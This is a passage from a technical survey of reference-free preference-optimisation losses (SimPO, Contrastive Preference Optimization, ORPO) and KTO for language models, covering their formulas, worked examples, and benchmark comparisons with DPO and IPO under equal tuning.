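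Each setting was run only once, so the odd result that the middle-sized model did worst may be chance. But there was a large difference between the bonus and the penalty, which reversed the bonus's sign to discourage randomness. The penalty prevented overoptimisation in the smallest model but not in the 2.8-billion-parameter one. Neither the bonus nor the penalty reliably replaces a reference.

### SimPO: average log-probability and a margin

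*SimPO* changes the reference-free loss in two ways:

−log σ((β/|y_w|) log π(y_w|x) − (β/|y_l|) log π(y_l|x) − γ)

Here |y| is the number of tokens in a response and γ is a positive target margin. A β of 2 to 2.5 and a γ of 0.5 to 1.5 usually work well. Çağatan and Akgün point out that both changes are practical additions that do not follow from the maximum-entropy objective.

In DPO, the reference cancels most of the effect of response length. SimPO has no reference, so it divides each response's log-probability by its length instead. Without either correction, a model trained to prefer a long response to a short one must inflate the probability of long text in general. When Meng, Xia and Chen, who designed SimPO, removed the division, their models wrote longer and worse answers.

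The target margin does not hold the model back. For two responses of 500 tokens, with β = 2 and γ = 1, the loss equals

−log σ(0.004 × [policy margin − 250])

In this case, SimPO is equivalent to DPO with β = 0.004 and an imaginary reference whose log-probability is always 250 nats higher for the preferred response than for the rejected one. If the policy's own log-probability margin between the two responses starts at zero, the gradient weight starts at 0.73 and is still 0.5 when the margin reaches 250 nats. IPO lowers margins that exceed its target, whereas SimPO keeps raising them, but more slowly. As SimPO's margin parameter γ increases, text quality first improves and then declines.

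Çağatan and Akgün nevertheless argue that γ substitutes for the reference margin. In a DPO run with the smallest Pythia model, the reference margins stayed within a fairly narrow range, which suggested to them that the reference mainly contributes a bounded margin. However, their plot shows batch averages, which hide differences between pairs. Yang and colleagues measured reference margins for individual pairs and found wide variation, which a constant γ cannot reproduce.

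*SimPO* reports that its trained models have a low KL divergence from their starting point even without a KL penalty. It attributes this to three factors outside the loss: a small learning rate, preference data that cover many subjects and tasks, and the ability of large language models to learn from new data without forgetting what they knew.

### Supervised losses: Contrastive Preference Optimization and ORPO

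Contrastive Preference Optimization, which its inventors developed for machine translation, adds a supervised term to the plain reference-free loss:

−log σ(β × policy margin) − λ log π(y_w|x)

It is unrelated to the Constrained Preference Optimization of Yang and colleagues. The first term shrinks as the margin grows, while the second keeps raising the probability of the preferred response. Like the supervised losses added to DPO, it counteracts likelihood displacement but does not control where the remaining probability goes. It pulls the model towards the preferred responses in the data rather than towards the model's starting point.

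Odds Ratio Preference Optimization (ORPO) also has a supervised term. Let p(y) be the geometric mean of a response's token probabilities, so that log p(y) is its average log-probability. *RainbowPO* (2024) gives the loss as

−log p(y_w) − λ log σ(log[p(y_w)/(1 − p(y_w))] − log[p(y_l)/(1 − p(y_l))])

The original version starts from a base model and needs no separate supervised stage. The first term trains the model to answer, and the second trains it to favour the answers people prefer.

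*ORPO* (2024) argues for odds over probabilities because they lower the probability of the rejected response less. Suppose p(y_w) is 0.5 and the loss requires a difference of 2 between the two logarithms. Then p(y_l) has to fall to 0.119 if the loss uses odds, and to 0.068 if it uses probabilities. The smaller drop matters when the model is still learning to answer, since a rejected response also contains much ordinary language that the model must still be able to produce. The advantage disappears when both values of p are small, because odds and probabilities are then nearly equal.

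Gorbatovski and colleagues tested whether ORPO needs its supervised term. They trained Llama 3.1 8B on UltraFeedback and tuned the learning rate for each version.

| Training | AlpacaEval 2, length-corrected (%) | Arena-Hard (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Supervised only | 6.7 | 3.5 |
| ORPO from the base model | 14.8 | 8.4 |
| Supervised, then ORPO with its supervised term | 13.4 | 7.7 |
| Supervised, then ORPO without that term | 24.1 | 15.3 |
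| Supervised, then DPO | 23.4 | 17.5 |

Moving ORPO's supervised training into a separate stage raised the AlpacaEval score by more than nine points, but keeping the supervised term in the loss after that stage lost the whole gain. ORPO therefore needed neither a reference nor a supervised loss to avoid collapse in a single pass at a learning rate of 5 × 10⁻⁷. The supervised term seems to have prevented useful changes to the model, although it may still be worth keeping in longer runs.

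### Small steps from the starting weights

Without the reference, the remaining restraint comes from the training setup. Like DPO, all these methods start from a working model, use a tiny learning rate and stop early. *Mechanistic Analysis of Alignment Algorithms in Language Models* (2026) uses typical settings, with one pass through the data and a learning rate of 5 × 10⁻⁷ for both DPO and SimPO. Its learning rate for ORPO is ten times higher.

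A small learning rate and a short training run tightly limit how far the model's weights can move. In Gorbatovski and colleagues' experiments, one pass through the 61,135 pairs of UltraFeedback takes about 478 steps. The Adam optimiser changes each weight by at most about the learning rate per step, and the learning rate falls steadily from 5 × 10⁻⁷ to zero. By this rough calculation, no weight can move by more than about 0.0001 over the whole run.

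The learning rate and the length of the run limit how far the weights can move, but they don't directly limit how much the model's text can change. Tiny changes to billions of weights can add up to a large change in a response's probability, and the limit applies equally to good and bad changes. The limit also doubles if a run lasts twice as long at the same average learning rate, and nothing in the loss pulls the model back towards its starting point.

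Reference-free methods do not always need a lower learning rate. Çağatan and Akgün note that one published SimPO run on Llama 3 used a higher learning rate than the corresponding DPO run. They attribute stability in training on fixed pairs to a combination of learning rate, margin and model size, and consider a reference neither necessary nor sufficient for stability.

### KTO keeps the reference and drops the pairs

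Kahneman-Tversky Optimization (KTO) makes the opposite choice. It keeps the reference but learns from single responses, each marked as desirable or undesirable, so it can use a thumbs-up or thumbs-down from a user. Its name refers to prospect theory, in which people judge outcomes as gains or losses from some baseline. If r̂(y) = β log[π(y|x)/π_ref(y|x)] is the implicit reward, the loss is

−λ_w σ(r̂(y) − z) for a desirable response

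−λ_l σ(z − r̂(y)) for an undesirable one

The weights λ_w and λ_l set how much each kind of response counts. The baseline z is β KL(π‖π_ref), averaged over the dataset's prompts. In its list of losses, *SimPO* prints the loss's second term with a plus sign, which would train the model to produce undesirable responses.

The baseline is therefore the average implicit reward of the model's current responses. A response counts as good if its implicit reward is above that average. In the running example at β = 1, the optimal policy has a baseline of 0.32. Response C, with an implicit reward of 0.97, is above the baseline, while B (−0.03) and A (−1.03) are below it.

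Computing z exactly requires fresh samples from the model for every prompt. Estimating it from stored responses assumes they resemble the model's own, which becomes less true as the model changes. If the stored responses in the example came from the reference, their average implicit reward would be −0.33, and B would count as better than average instead of worse. Using one baseline for all prompts also assumes the model has moved about equally far from the reference on each. Suppose β is 0.1 and the model has moved 2 nats on short factual questions and 40 nats on essays, with equal numbers of both. The shared baseline is then 2.1, so an essay with the average implicit reward for essays (4.0) counts as good, and a factual answer with the average for factual answers (0.2) counts as bad.

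Although z contains the KL divergence, it is not a KL penalty. If the software holds z fixed when it computes the gradient, z does not push the policy towards the reference. Papers accordingly describe β in KTO differently. *Intrinsic Mutual Information as a Modulator for Preference Optimization* (2026) describes it as controlling how far the policy moves from the reference, while *GPO* (2025), a paper on training models to reason, describes it as adjusting the aversion to risk.

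KTO's main restraint is the shape of its loss, which flattens in both directions. The gradient is proportional to σ(1 − σ), which is 0.25 at the baseline and 0.007 when the implicit reward is 5 above or below it. By contrast, DPO gives a weight of 0.993 to a pair that the model misranks by 5. KTO therefore largely ignores responses that strongly contradict their labels, which limits the harm from wrong labels but also limits what the model learns from difficult responses that are labelled correctly.

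Gorbatovski and colleagues did not test KTO, but they tested four other losses that score each response separately. Llama 3.1 8B scored between 20.8 and 23.2 on AlpacaEval 2 when trained with these losses, against 26.8 to 28.3 with four losses that compare the two responses. They suggest that separate scoring wastes the model's capacity on shifting both responses' scores by the same amount, which changes the loss without improving the ranking. KTO's loss also changes under such shifts when z is held fixed.

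### Do the gains survive equal tuning?

The argument for reference-free training relied largely on benchmark results from 2024. *SimPO* reported these scores for two versions of Mistral 7B, with the AlpacaEval 2 figures corrected for response length.

| Method | Base: AlpacaEval 2 | Base: Arena-Hard | Instruct: AlpacaEval 2 | Instruct: Arena-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 15.1 | 10.4 | 26.8 | 16.3 |
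| IPO | 11.8 | 7.5 | 20.3 | 16.2 |
| KTO | 13.1 | 5.6 | 24.5 | 17.9 |
| Contrastive Preference Optimization | 9.8 | 6.9 | 23.8 | 22.6 |
| ORPO | 14.7 | 7.0 | 24.5 | 20.8 |
| SimPO | 21.5 | 16.6 | 32.1 | 21.0 |

Only SimPO beat DPO throughout. ORPO's earlier reputation for outperforming DPO was partly due to a poor choice of β for DPO. ORPO's published score of 14.7 was higher than the score of Liu and colleagues' DPO-trained Mistral at a β of 0.1, the usual value at the time, but lower than DPO's score at the best β.

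The comparison by Gorbatovski and colleagues, published in its final form in 2026, is the most careful test of SimPO's lead because they tuned each method separately. They used the improved version of ORPO, which has a separate supervised stage and an added β. The table gives percentages for length-corrected AlpacaEval 2 on two Llama models, Arena-Hard on the larger one, and the average of six mathematics benchmarks on Qwen 2.5 14B.

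| Method | Llama 3B, AlpacaEval 2 | Llama 8B, AlpacaEval 2 | Llama 8B, Arena-Hard | Qwen 14B, mathematics |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 11.4 | 26.8 | 19.0 | 32.8 |
| IPO | 11.2 | 28.2 | 19.1 | 32.3 |
| SimPO | 10.6 | 27.7 | 21.5 | 31.5 |
| ORPO | 10.7 | 28.3 | 20.9 | 32.8 |

SimPO's advantage over DPO on AlpacaEval falls to less than a point with the 8-billion-parameter model, which is within the margin of error, and DPO is ahead with the smaller model. DPO also leads SimPO in mathematics, by 1.3 points here and by a similar amount with the 7-billion-parameter Qwen. SimPO keeps a lead of 2.5 points on Arena-Hard, where each score has a margin of error of about two points. SimPO was run with only one learning rate at 8 billion parameters, so a fuller search might have improved its scores a little.

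The effect of tuning is clearest for the base version of Mistral 7B. In the 2024 results, IPO was almost ten points behind SimPO on AlpacaEval. In the later comparison, with IPO's β at 0.001, IPO scored 24.5 and SimPO 23.1. SimPO still led on Arena-Hard, 22.3 to 15.9. Most of the reported gain from dropping the reference therefore disappears when the reference-based methods have a well-chosen β, but the advantage on Arena-Hard may be real.

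The best values of β also show how little the reference restrains DPO in such runs. The best β for the 8-billion-parameter Llama was 0.003, which sets a target margin of 462 nats for a pair on which 80% of people agree. At that setting, DPO relies on small steps to restrain the model almost as much as SimPO does. In mathematics, the best β was higher, at 0.05 for the larger Qwen model and 0.1 for the smaller one.

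Dropping the reference does not make tuning easier. SimPO's best β ranged from 0.5 for summaries to 20 for mathematics, and its best ratio of γ to β was 0.8 for one Qwen model and 0.05 for the other. *ξ-DPO* (2026) attributes part of this difficulty to how the two settings interact, and replaces them with a single threshold, which it calculates before training from the spread of reward gaps. Other researchers combine SimPO with DPO, as in α-DPO, which has a setting that moves the loss gradually from SimPO at 0 to DPO at 1.

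A reference still has practical benefits. Gorbatovski and colleagues measured KL divergence from the starting model and found that a large β brings it close to zero for DPO but not for methods based on odds. In their hyperparameter search, methods with a reference lost less quality at poor combinations of β and learning rate, although their best scores were no higher. DPO and IPO also outperformed the other methods when the starting model had seen only 1–5% of the supervised data.
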